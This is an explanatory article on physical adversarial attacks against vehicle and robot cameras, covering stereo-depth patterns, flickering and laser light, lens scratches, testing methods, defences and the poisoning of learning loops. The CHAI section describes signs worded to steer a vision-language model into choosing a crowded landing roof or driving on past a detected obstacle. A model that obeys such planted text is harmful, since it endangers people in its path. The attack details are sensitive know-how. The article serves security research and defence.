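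Small differences determine which candidate is chosen. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their two views. They report that an attacker can use it to control the false depth finely, without machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In the invented camera, making an obstacle at 12 m appear to be at 32 m takes an error of only 4.4 pixels, while making one at 14 m appear to be at 2 m takes an error of 36 pixels.

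The attacker needs only a surface in the camera's view, not access to the camera itself. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team found the same underlying weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and a second commercial camera. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, and in a simulator the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

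In the driving test, however, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle instead of printing it, according to the university, so the limits of projectors in daylight probably apply to the result.

There is also evidence that simple repetition doesn't always fool the software. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simply repeated pattern stood 7 m away, and the software estimated its distance as 7.1 m. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the gaps within the pattern. The two findings may differ because of the size of the pattern, the software or the edges of the patch, which don't repeat and can help the matcher find the correct match. A correct distance in a test with one striped board therefore doesn't show that the camera can resist this kind of attack.

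Other attacks on stereo cameras use more elaborate designs. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches among kinds of pattern instead of adjusting individual pixels, and its tests included a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in difficult conditions such as low light, it could give more than 40 per cent of the measured pixels a clearly wrong disparity, while patches optimised pixel by pixel had almost no effect. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching*, cover a whole object with a texture that works from different viewpoints and can make the object blend into its background in the depth map. An older attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), shines two strong lights at the camera instead of using a pattern. The software matches one light in the left image with the other light in the right image, so a false obstacle appears nearby.

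Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose one that uses the matcher's own similarity scores. One shift usually fits an ordinary surface much better than the rest, but on stripes several shifts score nearly the same, and the software can treat that tie as a warning. The University of Florida says a software change does this for traditional algorithms, and that the team modified the learned models to respond differently to repeating patterns. This kind of defence also helps with fences, which can cause the same error without an attacker, according to Sara Rampazzi, who led the research. When the scores tie, however, the two pictures may not contain enough information to determine the distance, and the system then needs another source, such as radar.

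Patterns can also distort estimates of an object's position by changing how the object looks from different angles. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern makes the estimated box around an object drift a little further with each frame as the viewing angle changes. The software then predicts that the object will cross the vehicle's path, and in the case study the vehicle braked unnecessarily. The paper suggests checking for consistency over time as a possible defence, but the check would have to detect more than sudden jumps because this error grows smoothly.

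### Signs addressed to a model that can read

Some newer systems pass their camera images to a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Because the model can read, text in the scene can influence its answer as an instruction would. Luis Burbano and colleagues built an attack that exploits this in *CHAI* (2025).

One example is a drone that has to make an emergency landing. It photographs two roofs, one empty and one full of people, and uses a model to choose the safer one. The attacker has put a sign on the crowded roof, worded to make the model choose that roof. The other applications are a driving agent and a drone that searches for a missing police car. For most of the applications, the attack program searches for the best wording, letter colour and background colour.

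The attacker has to get a sign into view but doesn't have to touch the vehicle. The Decoder reports a success rate above 87 per cent in physical tests of printed signs with a robot vehicle, under different lighting and from different angles. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish also worked, so passers-by might not understand a sign that works on the model.

In one test the model recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but still concluded that driving forward was safe after reading a sign that told it to go on. A tester who counts only missed obstacles would have recorded this as a success. Blurring or smoothing the picture is unlikely to help much, because the attack works through legible text, and making the attacker's sign unreadable may make real signs unreadable too.

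The Decoder quotes Burbano as saying that these attacks call for new defences. One sensible rule is to keep the decision to stop outside the language model, so that the vehicle stops for any obstacle detected in its path, whatever text the model has read. This would not protect the landing drone, which relies on the model to choose between two roofs.

### Light timed to the exposure

People at the scene can see a printed sign, but they may not notice a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye.

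In a camera with a rolling shutter, which reads its rows one after another, such flicker produces stripes. If neighbouring rows start their exposure a time t apart and each collects light for a time T, a flash of length τ reaches about

(T + τ) / t

rows and misses the others. Take invented values of 15 microseconds between rows and one millisecond each for the exposure and the flash. The flash brightens about 133 rows, which in a picture of 1,080 rows is a clear stripe. If the camera lengthens its exposure to 10 milliseconds in the dark, the same flash covers about 733 rows and the stripe becomes a broad smear.

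Sayles and colleagues used this effect in 2021 to mislead an image classifier. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reports that later attacks of this type have erased objects and imitated traffic-light signals. The attacker usually has to measure how the target camera reads out its rows, and some versions also need exact synchronisation with it. A global shutter exposes all rows together, so the stripes cannot form.

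Domeke and colleagues attack a different step. A camera with high dynamic range (HDR) often takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them, using the short ones for bright areas and the long ones for dark areas. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same throughout. Their attack, called FLASH, breaks this assumption with a pulsing lamp. The extra light that exposure b receives is

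Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt, taken over the interval in which exposure b collects light

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera and p(t) is between 0 (lamp off) and 1 (fully on). The attack needs Q_b to differ enough between exposures. For one commercial sensor, the paper cites exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A very short flash at a random moment is about 60 times as likely to fall in the longest as in the shortest.

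The extra light can make the picture darker. One plausible explanation is that the flash saturates the long exposure, so the software discards it and keeps only a short exposure, in which a dim scene is nearly black. Manufacturers keep their merging software secret, so the researchers could observe only the final picture.

The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera and a rough aim, but doesn't need to touch the camera, know its software or synchronise exactly with it. Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dim room with the lamp two metres away. They compared the attack with steady light of the same measured strength and with flashing at random frequencies. The figures below give the share of frames that were at least 80 per cent darker than in each comparison recording.

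| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Frames go dark intermittently |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter than in steady light, but some dark frames compared with random flashing |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
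| Raspberry Pi AI Camera, Kodak FZ45, onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Mostly brightening, or local loss of contrast |

The often quoted 50 per cent for the iPhone falls by half when the control is random flashing, so the choice of control matters a lot. Few frames from the camera without HDR went almost black, but 27 to 30 per cent were at least 50 per cent darker than expected from the control, which means that strong pulsing light disturbs more than the HDR merging step.

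 In exact terms, those frames had at most half the brightness of the control recording.

In one comparison using the Wyze camera, the scene's median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashing and 9.0 under attack. The attack therefore left the picture far darker than steady or random light did, but only about a fifth darker than with no lamp. These medians imply a fall of 87 per cent from steady light, whereas the paper elsewhere gives a median fall of 42.6 per cent, so the two figures probably come from different recordings or calculations. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty with steady or random light.

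The attack works better in the dark. In simulation, a lamp four metres away reduced the brightness of the night-time picture by between 15 and 80 per cent as its power rose from 2 to 20 watts. By day, the same lamps changed the brightness by less than 4 per cent. The effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres. The team also tested the attack on a parked car with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 per cent of frames, and the display stopped showing a planned path. The researchers don't claim to know which part of OpenPilot caused the path to disappear.

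The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that doesn't fit. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, rejected no clean ones, and cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. The tests ran in the researchers' own three-exposure software and covered only night scenes. If the pulses corrupt two of the three exposures, the defence could discard the clean one, so a manufacturer should test that case as well. An operator can't add this defence to a finished camera, because the camera doesn't output the separate exposures. The operator may be able to switch HDR off, but the camera then performs worse in backlight and at night. When buying a new camera, the operator can choose one whose sensor captures bright and dark detail simultaneously, a type that FLASH does not target.

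### A laser that activates a patch

A sticker affects every vehicle that passes, which increases the chance that someone notices. *L-HAWK*, presented by Liu, Liu and colleagues in February 2025, combines a printed patch with a laser to avoid this. The patch is harmless until the attacker aims a pulsed laser at one vehicle's camera. The rolling shutter turns the pulses into a coloured stripe, and the stripe and patch together mislead the model.

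The attacker chooses the patch δ and the stripe t together by minimising

𝔼_{x, η} [ L*( x, δ, t + η ) ]

Here x is a picture of the scene, η is the noise from laser light scattering in the lens, and L* measures how far the result is from what the attacker wants. The stripe must be one that a real laser could produce, given its power, distance and angle and the ambient light. The averaging serves the same purpose as in expectation over transformation. To estimate η, the researchers took the difference between the average frame with the laser off and the average frame with it on. Their noise modelling raised the average success rate from 41.8 to 94.4 per cent, so an attacker who relies on a simple simulation would do much worse.

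The attack can hide an object, create a false one or change a label. Its average success rate was 91.9 per cent at 50 metres. An earlier attack, TPatch, used sound to disturb the camera's image stabilisation and reached 59 per cent at 7 metres. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether a trial was a single frame or a whole pass, so readers can't infer from the 91.9 per cent how often a car would misread the object for an entire approach.

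L-HAWK requires more of the attacker than a sticker does. The attacker has to put up the patch, obtain a camera of the same model, know the vision model or rely on a substitute model, and hit the camera with a laser. Earlier laser attacks also needed constant adjustment. *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a static laser attack that does not, and a real-time defence.

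A global shutter would prevent the stripe that L-HAWK relies on, though a strong laser could still dazzle the camera. The attack is hard to investigate afterwards, because a second car can drive past the patch and read everything correctly. The stripe appears only in the frames that the target car recorded, so to investigate, an operator has to keep the original images as well as the list of detected objects.

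### Stickers, lenses and scratches on the camera

The remaining attacks change the camera's optics. They need physical access to the vehicle, but they then stay on it as it moves. Li, Schmidt and Kolter put a translucent printed sticker on the lens in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). LensAttack, a later method, places an extra lens in front of the camera so that objects appear larger or smaller, which changes their estimated distance. Both alter every frame, but someone who cleans or inspects the camera is likely to notice them.

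*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* uses a scratch, which looks less suspicious. When a small, bright light such as a headlight shines on the scratch, the scratch scatters some of the light and a streak appears in the picture. The streak's position depends on both the scratch and the light. If q is a point on the line where the scratch projects onto the picture, ŝ is the direction of that line and r is the position of the light, the centre of the streak is

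c = q + [ (r − q) · ŝ ] ŝ

This is the point on the line closest to the light. The attacker sets the line when she makes the scratch, while r depends on the scene. If the light belongs to the car ahead, the streak moves with that car from frame to frame. The further the light is from the line, the weaker the streak.

The attacker needs a few minutes alone with the camera, for example while a car is parked or being serviced, and rough knowledge of its optics and the kind of model it uses.

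(The minutes are an estimate, since the paper gives only a window comparable to routine parking, servicing or inspection.) The attacker can design the scratch in advance using a substitute model and never has to return.

The team first added simulated streaks to recorded driving scenes and measured how the estimated distance to a vehicle changed, as a percentage of the true distance. These are the night-time results for three models that estimate depth from a single camera.

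| Depth model | Random scratches | Scratches meant to bring the vehicle closer | Scratches meant to push it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

For a vehicle 20 m away, a shift of −32.4 per cent is about 6.5 m. The attacker can't count on the full effect, because the scratch has to work on vehicles she has never seen. On new scenes with a similar viewing geometry, the shift kept 24 to 92 per cent of its size, depending on the model, the direction and the time of day. Models that detect whole objects in three dimensions were much less sensitive, with shifts of at most 8.5 per cent.

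For the physical test, two cameras stood together, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, while a car drove towards them. The effect was strongest at distances between 15 and 30 m. In the clearest case, the estimated distance was about 20 m through the clean cover and about 26 m through the scratched one. When the car's lights were off at night, the same scratched cover changed the estimates by only +0.1 per cent with one model and −1.6 per cent with another, which is good evidence that the light triggers the error. But night-time readings through two clean covers also differed by 3.3 and 5.7 per cent, so small shifts in such a test are weak evidence that scratches have an effect.

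A second lens doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, it reported a surface 21 m away as about 2 m away. In the hypothetical camera described earlier, that would be a disparity of 42 pixels instead of 4.

Software did not stop the attack either. Removing flare from the image reduced the shift but could also remove real details. General image enhancement sometimes made the shift larger. Adversarial training failed once the attacker computed a new scratch for the retrained model. The projector studies did not include this kind of adaptive test. Replacing the cover removes the fault, but only if someone realises that the cover is causing it. The team has not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where the greater distance between the scratch and the lens would change the streak.

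### Why such a fault passes for wear

Lenses and covers get scratched in ordinary use, and a streak around a headlight looks like the flare from any worn or dirty lens. A technician who finds a deliberate scratch could therefore attribute it to wear. The random scratches in the table also shifted the estimated distance, which makes that explanation more credible. With MonoDepth2 at night, they shifted it almost as far as scratches designed to make the vehicle seem farther away.

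The timing also makes the fault harder to diagnose. A workshop that examines the camera by day in even, diffuse light will see no streak and correct distances, and may blame glare for a night-time incident. The streak moves with the light and disappears when it goes out, unlike dirt on the lens, which marks the same part of every picture.

Other attacks also resemble problems that occur without an attacker. Domeke and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary LED lights disturbed the merging of exposures, and fences can cause errors in a stereo camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses blur to imitate dust and dirt on a lens, and tests it alongside LensAttack as one of eight ways to disturb a camera.

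To check for a scratch, a technician can move a small bright lamp across the camera's field of view in a dark room, then repeat the test with a new cover on the same camera. If the streaks disappear, the fault was in the old cover, whether or not the damage was deliberate. Until someone runs this test, the scratch can cause errors whenever the conditions are right. If the system also trains on its own distance estimates, wrong estimates can keep entering the training data without the attacker returning.

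## Testing the whole system, from misread frame to wrong action

Most published success rates for lit signs, stickers and similar attacks measure how often frames are misread. Even a high rate doesn't always lead to a wrong action, so a useful test has to follow the error from the frame to the action. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested known attacks meant to hide a stop sign, using five combinations of attack and detector. In the most successful combination, the detector missed the sign in 71 per cent of frames, but in a driving simulator the car still stopped for the attacked sign at every speed at which it stopped for a clean one.

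### The test in order

A tester first states the harm to rule out as a measurable action. For the 30 sign under the lamp, the harm might be that the car exceeds 40 km/h in the 200 metres after the sign. Some driver-assistance systems only display the limit, so for them the harm is a wrong or missing limit when the driver needs it. An end-to-end system may not produce a label, so *AD²* (2026) defines an attack by its effect on the driving commands.

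Next, the tester specifies what the attacker knows about the model, how much she can spend, how long she can stay at the scene and how many patterns she can try beforehand. If she can buy the same car, she can try 50 patterns in private and bring only the best one. In that case, the tester should also pick the best pattern, measure it again in fresh passes, and report that result beside the average.

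The test conditions should cover the distances, angles, speeds and light the vehicle will encounter. Attackers often prepare for a narrower range. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes they commonly simulate, including rotations of up to 15 degrees and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. That is a fivefold range of sizes, but a sign grows tenfold in the image as a car approaches from 50 metres to 5. The survey also lists the lack of a uniform physical test as an unsolved problem.

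The camera has to follow the lane for the angles to be realistic, because real signs stand at the roadside. Earlier studies moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to imitate other angles. Speed matters because it changes the braking distance, which in the simulated car was about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. A car that first recognises the stop sign at 18 metres can therefore stop in time at 30 mph but not at 35 mph. Each result also needs a light-meter reading.

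Clean passes serve as controls for results such as the 71 per cent above. That figure is an average over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres. The detector, YOLOv2, never found even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres, so the five furthest bands counted almost entirely as successes for the attacker. Scored the same way, the clean sign went undetected in 66 per cent of frames, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Clean and attacked passes should alternate so that a change in the light affects both.

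Finally, the tester records three results for every pass.

| Level | What counts as a success for the attacker | Example with the lit 30 sign |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The model gives the wrong output for one image | The classifier answers 80 |
| Pass | The system holds the wrong reading when it matters | The car adopts 80 as it passes the sign |
| Action | The vehicle does what the test set out to rule out | The car exceeds 40 km/h in the next 200 metres |

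Many attack papers still measure only the model's output. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model vehicle, but these rates do not show how a car would react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in a closed loop, where the car's movements change what its camera sees next. *MetAdv* (2025) is a platform for such tests. It can connect a simulator to a physical vehicle and includes ten physical attacks.

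A simulator is a safe place to look for dangerous conditions, but its results depend on how it generates errors. Wang's team filmed printed signs outdoors, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and then made the simulator drop detections at random to match those rates. Suppose a tracker deletes a sign after six missed frames in a row, and each frame has a 10 per cent chance of a miss. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of any given six frames is one in a million. On a road, glare or viewing angle affects neighbouring frames alike, so long gaps are more likely. The simulator may therefore have made the car look safer than it was.

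### Counting passes instead of frames

Suppose that a vehicle makes 20 independent passes of 100 frames each and the attack never succeeds. If the true success rate per pass is p, the chance of seeing no success in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 20, the bound is about 14 per cent. A tester who treats the 2,000 frames as independent trials gets about 0.15 per cent, which is too low by a factor of more than 90. Frames from one pass share the same sign, light and route, so a system that reads the sign correctly in one frame will probably read it correctly in the next. The extra frames add little information about what will happen on another day.

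| Independent passes without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on success per pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Repeated test passes may not be independent. Twenty passes in one afternoon, with one print of one pattern, support a conclusion only about that print in that afternoon's light. If the result is meant to cover other conditions, such as winter evenings, the tester has to include them.

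### From "no need to worry" to redesigned attacks

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made the early case for scepticism in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, one attack cut the detection rate from 65 to 29 per cent. At one and a half metres, the rate was 28 per cent for clean signs and 27 per cent for altered ones. They concluded that a moving car would misread such a sign only over a small range of distances and would make the right decision most of the time.

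The evidence was thin, because the detector missed 72 per cent of clean signs and an attack could therefore have little measurable effect. One of their attacks on a separate classifier also worked better from further away, and the patterns were not computed to survive changes of distance. Later that year, three of the four authors published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, though the method needed large changes to the image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

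The sceptics had a better argument in trackers, which bridge short gaps in detection. An attack has to keep the sign from being detected until the tracker drops it, and before the car comes within braking distance. The attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced failed to do this. Under one of them, the detector could still find the sign in 90 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

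The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the tracker and the car's braking distance. A sign of real size L at distance D appears in the picture with size s = fL/D, where f is the focal length. A car moving at constant speed therefore records more frames in which the sign is small than frames in which it is large, with the number at each size proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally. The redesigned attacks weighted them by 1/s² and concentrated on the distances from which the car could still stop.

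| Attack, detector and speed | Missed frames, original | Missed frames, redesigned | Runs past the stop line, original | Runs past the stop line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2, 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

RP2 and FTE are published attacks. The table shows the speed at which each redesigned attack did best, and at 25 mph the two FTE attacks succeeded in only 4 and 1 of 10 runs. The new weighting alone raised RP2's share of missed frames by just three percentage points, to 74.2 per cent, but the car ran past the line in 9 of 10 runs. Whether the car stops depends on where on the approach the misses fall, which the average over frames hardly reflects.

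The original attacks were also dangerous in some set-ups. With gentler braking and a tracker that dropped a sign after five missed frames, the original FTE attack sent the car past the line in half the runs at 35 mph. An existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer led to simulated collisions with a pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs before any redesign. The protection a tracker gives therefore depends on its settings, the brakes and the object.

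### Four commercial cars on a parking roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, reports the main recent test on production vehicles. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars and partly conceal which ones they used. The four are among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

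The team reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign: RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two substitute models because the cars' own software is secret. They then tested the cars on the roof of a parking structure, out of sight of public roads, driving towards a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car made three passes per set-up at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every sign that had no stickers.

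| Car | Signs it can read | Attack set-ups that hid the sign | Still remembered a sign after 60 seconds out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop and 25 mph | Stop: 2 of 6; 25 mph: 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 set-ups (6.7 per cent) worked, but both worked in all three passes. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when transferring their patterns to other academic models. FTE fooled one unidentified commercial vehicle in its own paper but failed on all four vehicles tested here.

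The low average should reassure the owner of C2 less than the owners of the other cars. An attacker who can test patterns on the same model would choose one of the two that work, so the failures of the other 28 set-ups wouldn't matter. For the other cars, three failed passes are weak evidence, because by the formula above they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent per pass. The team argues that identical results in all three passes make a different outcome in further passes unlikely. That is plausible at the same speed and in the same light, but it doesn't extend to a faster car at dusk. More passes would have been hard to fit in, since the tests already took over two hours per car and 30 attempts per sign would have taken at least ten hours, with the light changing throughout.

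Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

Later experiments, including the stereo-camera and pulsed-lamp attacks described earlier, have reached other parts of the driving system. Researchers staged all of these tests, so they are evidence of what an attacker could do, not of how often anyone does it on public roads.

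### What the car remembers

While looking for a reason for the many failures, the team found that C2, C3 and C4 keep signs in memory for an unusually long time. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. All three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops a hidden sign within about three seconds, but these systems store the sign and its position until the car has passed that position.

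This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to plant a false one. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the system could memorise it, whereas a false sign needs only one success. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v the speed and t the time the system needs to memorise a reading. The car then has m = d / (vt) chances. If the attack succeeds with probability x at each chance, independently of the others, then over a whole pass

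success in hiding a sign = xᵐ

success in planting a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

(The published version lets x vary with distance.) With five chances, which the team considers realistic at normal speeds, the results are as follows.

| Success at each chance | Hiding a sign for a whole pass | Planting a false sign during a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

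The team applied its formulas to measurements on academic detectors. With white-box access, RP2 hid a stop sign in 57 per cent of frames but, by the formulas, in only 6.6 per cent of passes. For SIB, the figures were 87 per cent of frames and 45 per cent of passes. Counted by frames, SIB's success rate for hiding signs was about three times its rate for planting them, but by the formulas it planted them in 88 per cent of passes, almost twice its rate for hiding them.

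Both formulas again assume that the chances are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, because the light and the print stay the same, both formulas reduce to x and the memory makes no difference. Real passes probably lie somewhere in between. The results from the cars also fit the explanation less well than expected. C1, the only car without the long memory, resisted every attack, and the only successes were against C2, which has it. Memory may contribute to the attacks' failures, but four cars are too few to show how much. The team also didn't try planting false signs in front of the cars, where the formulas predict the greater danger.

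When a car misreads one sign as another, such as the 30 read as an 80, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The attacker has to succeed from far away if the car keeps its first reading, or just before the car passes the sign if it keeps its last. A tester can find out which reading the car keeps by showing it one speed limit sign while it is stationary, swapping the sign for one with a different limit, and then driving past.

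### Comparing readings over time

A car can also check its own readings against each other. A detector normally labels an object without regard to how it moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which checks the label against the object's motion. A small neural network classifies the object by how the box around it moved and changed size over recent frames. If the detector reports a person but the box behaves like a car's, the system raises an alarm. In real-world tests with displayed and projected patterns, it caught 96 per cent of attacks on average.

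PercepGuard did much worse against attackers who kept the movement plausible. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on drones that follow a target, reduced its detection rate to 2.8 per cent. That is below its false-alarm rate of roughly 5 per cent on harmless cases, so its alarms were useless against this attack. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker shifted boxes slightly and left the labels unchanged, and PercepGuard detected 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

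In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) also check an object's parts, for example whether a supposed person has a human pose. They report that an attacker who knows about the check needs changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. This is an obstacle for someone who wants to stay unnoticed, but less of one for someone willing to paint a whole panel in plain view.

Another kind of check looks for a label that changes during an approach. In a case study in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a driving agent built on a language model sees a stop sign in three clean frames before the attacker turns it into a speed limit sign, and the agent notices the contradiction. The infrared lamp described earlier could make a sign's wrong label so steady that this check would have found almost nothing wrong. If the lamp is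 already on when the sign comes into view, there are no clean frames to contradict the wrong label.

PercepGuard wouldn't help with that sign either. It can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign by their movement, because both stand still at the roadside and grow in the picture in the same way.

### Comparing models and sensors

A more recent approach compares two models that look at the same frame. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run an object detector beside a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A detection counts as consistent if both models give it the same label in roughly the same place. If C_det is the consistent share of the detector's objects and C_seg that of the segmentation model's, the score for the frame is

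C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

Suppose the detector finds five objects, the segmentation model finds four, and three match. Then C_det is 0.6, C_seg is 0.75 and C is about 0.67. The system raises an alarm if C falls below a chosen threshold.

They tried 30 pairs of models on 1,000 road images. The best result was an AUC of 99.9 per cent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. All pairs exceeded 85 per cent. An attack on one model often fooled the other too, especially when both used the same type of underlying network, but the two models then usually made different mistakes, which still made the attack detectable.

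These were digital attacks on whole images, each computed against a single model. Defenders should also run a harder test, in which an attacker optimises one pattern to make both models give the same wrong label. Chen and colleagues also report catching a printed patch that made a detector miss traffic signs. But the score C covers the whole image, so it can hide a small error. If each model finds ten objects and their outputs differ only on the 30 sign, C is still 0.9. The paper gives 0.75 as an example of a threshold high enough to cause false alarms, so a threshold high enough to catch this error would probably be impractical. For signs, a separate score for each object would make more sense.

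Different types of sensor are less likely than two camera models to make the same mistake. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports the supplier Mobileye's claim that its system follows the LiDAR when the camera and radar disagree about whether to brake, so an attack on one sensor can't determine the outcome. Mobileye says it therefore doesn't regard the written-sign attack CHAI as a problem for its system. Mobileye's account is not a test result, but the principle is sound for solid obstacles. Even if an attacker hides a stop sign, a car can still brake for crossing traffic that it detects by radar.

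An attacker can also target several sensors at once. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, in which false LiDAR data agree with the camera image, so the attacker doesn't need to defeat a check that compares the two. Its inventors tested it on five models that combine the two sensors, including models that combine them only at the tracking stage.

Only the camera can read the number on a speed-limit sign, so a vote between sensors can't check it. The system can instead compare the reading with a map or with how other vehicles behave. Mobileye told Ismail that its system gives less weight to a sign that looks new and that other cars, including those with human drivers, haven't followed. That could catch a 30 sign misread as 80 in every frame. But a map can be out of date, and a car that always favours it over the camera would ignore a real temporary limit at roadworks. Human drivers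 see the real sign, so their behaviour gives an independent check. If the map takes its limits from cars with the same camera and model, though, the same lamp can make them all misread the sign, and the map will then confirm the wrong limit.

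## How far repeated manipulation can move a learning system

A map that takes its speed limits from passing cars is also an update loop. A system may have several loops, and some may run at a supplier's site without the camera operator's knowledge. A defender needs a list of all of them before estimating how far an attacker could move the system.

For each loop, the defender has to find out what data enters it, what check the data must pass, how much weight each new image gets, and how long the image or its effect lasts. The table gives plausible answers for four kinds of loop, though a real system may differ.

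| Update loop | What enters | Check | Weight of one image | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face template | Images of people the system has just accepted | Similarity to the current template | Large if the template averages only a few images | Until newer images displace it |
| Retraining on pseudo-labels | Stored images from many cameras | The model's own confidence, sometimes a human sample | Small, unless the developer repeats rare scenes | Until the developer deletes or relabels the image |
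| Test-time adaptation | Every incoming image, or most of them | Often only a confidence threshold | Set by the learning rate | Until a reset, or until later images undo the change |
| Shared map | Sign readings from passing cars | Agreement between several cars | Large on a quiet road | Until newer readings replace it |

The choice of which data enters the system determines what share of it the attacker controls. The check on incoming images limits how unusual each manipulated image can be. The weight given to each new image determines how far it moves the model, and the retention time determines how long older, clean images limit that movement. For one simple kind of learner, these quantities are enough to calculate how far an attacker can move the model.

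### A running average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that learns what normal data looks like and flags everything else. They had network traffic in mind, not cameras, but a face recognition system could update its template by the same rule. Suppose that it turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and stores the average c of n such vectors. It accepts a new vector x if x lies within a fixed distance r of c. Every accepted vector then moves the average:

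c′ = c + (x − c) / n

An attacker wants the system to accept a target A that lies outside this radius. If she submits A itself, the system rejects it and learns nothing from it. Her best choice is a vector at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of A. This moves the average, and the accepted region with it, by r/n, so her next vector can lie r/n closer to A.

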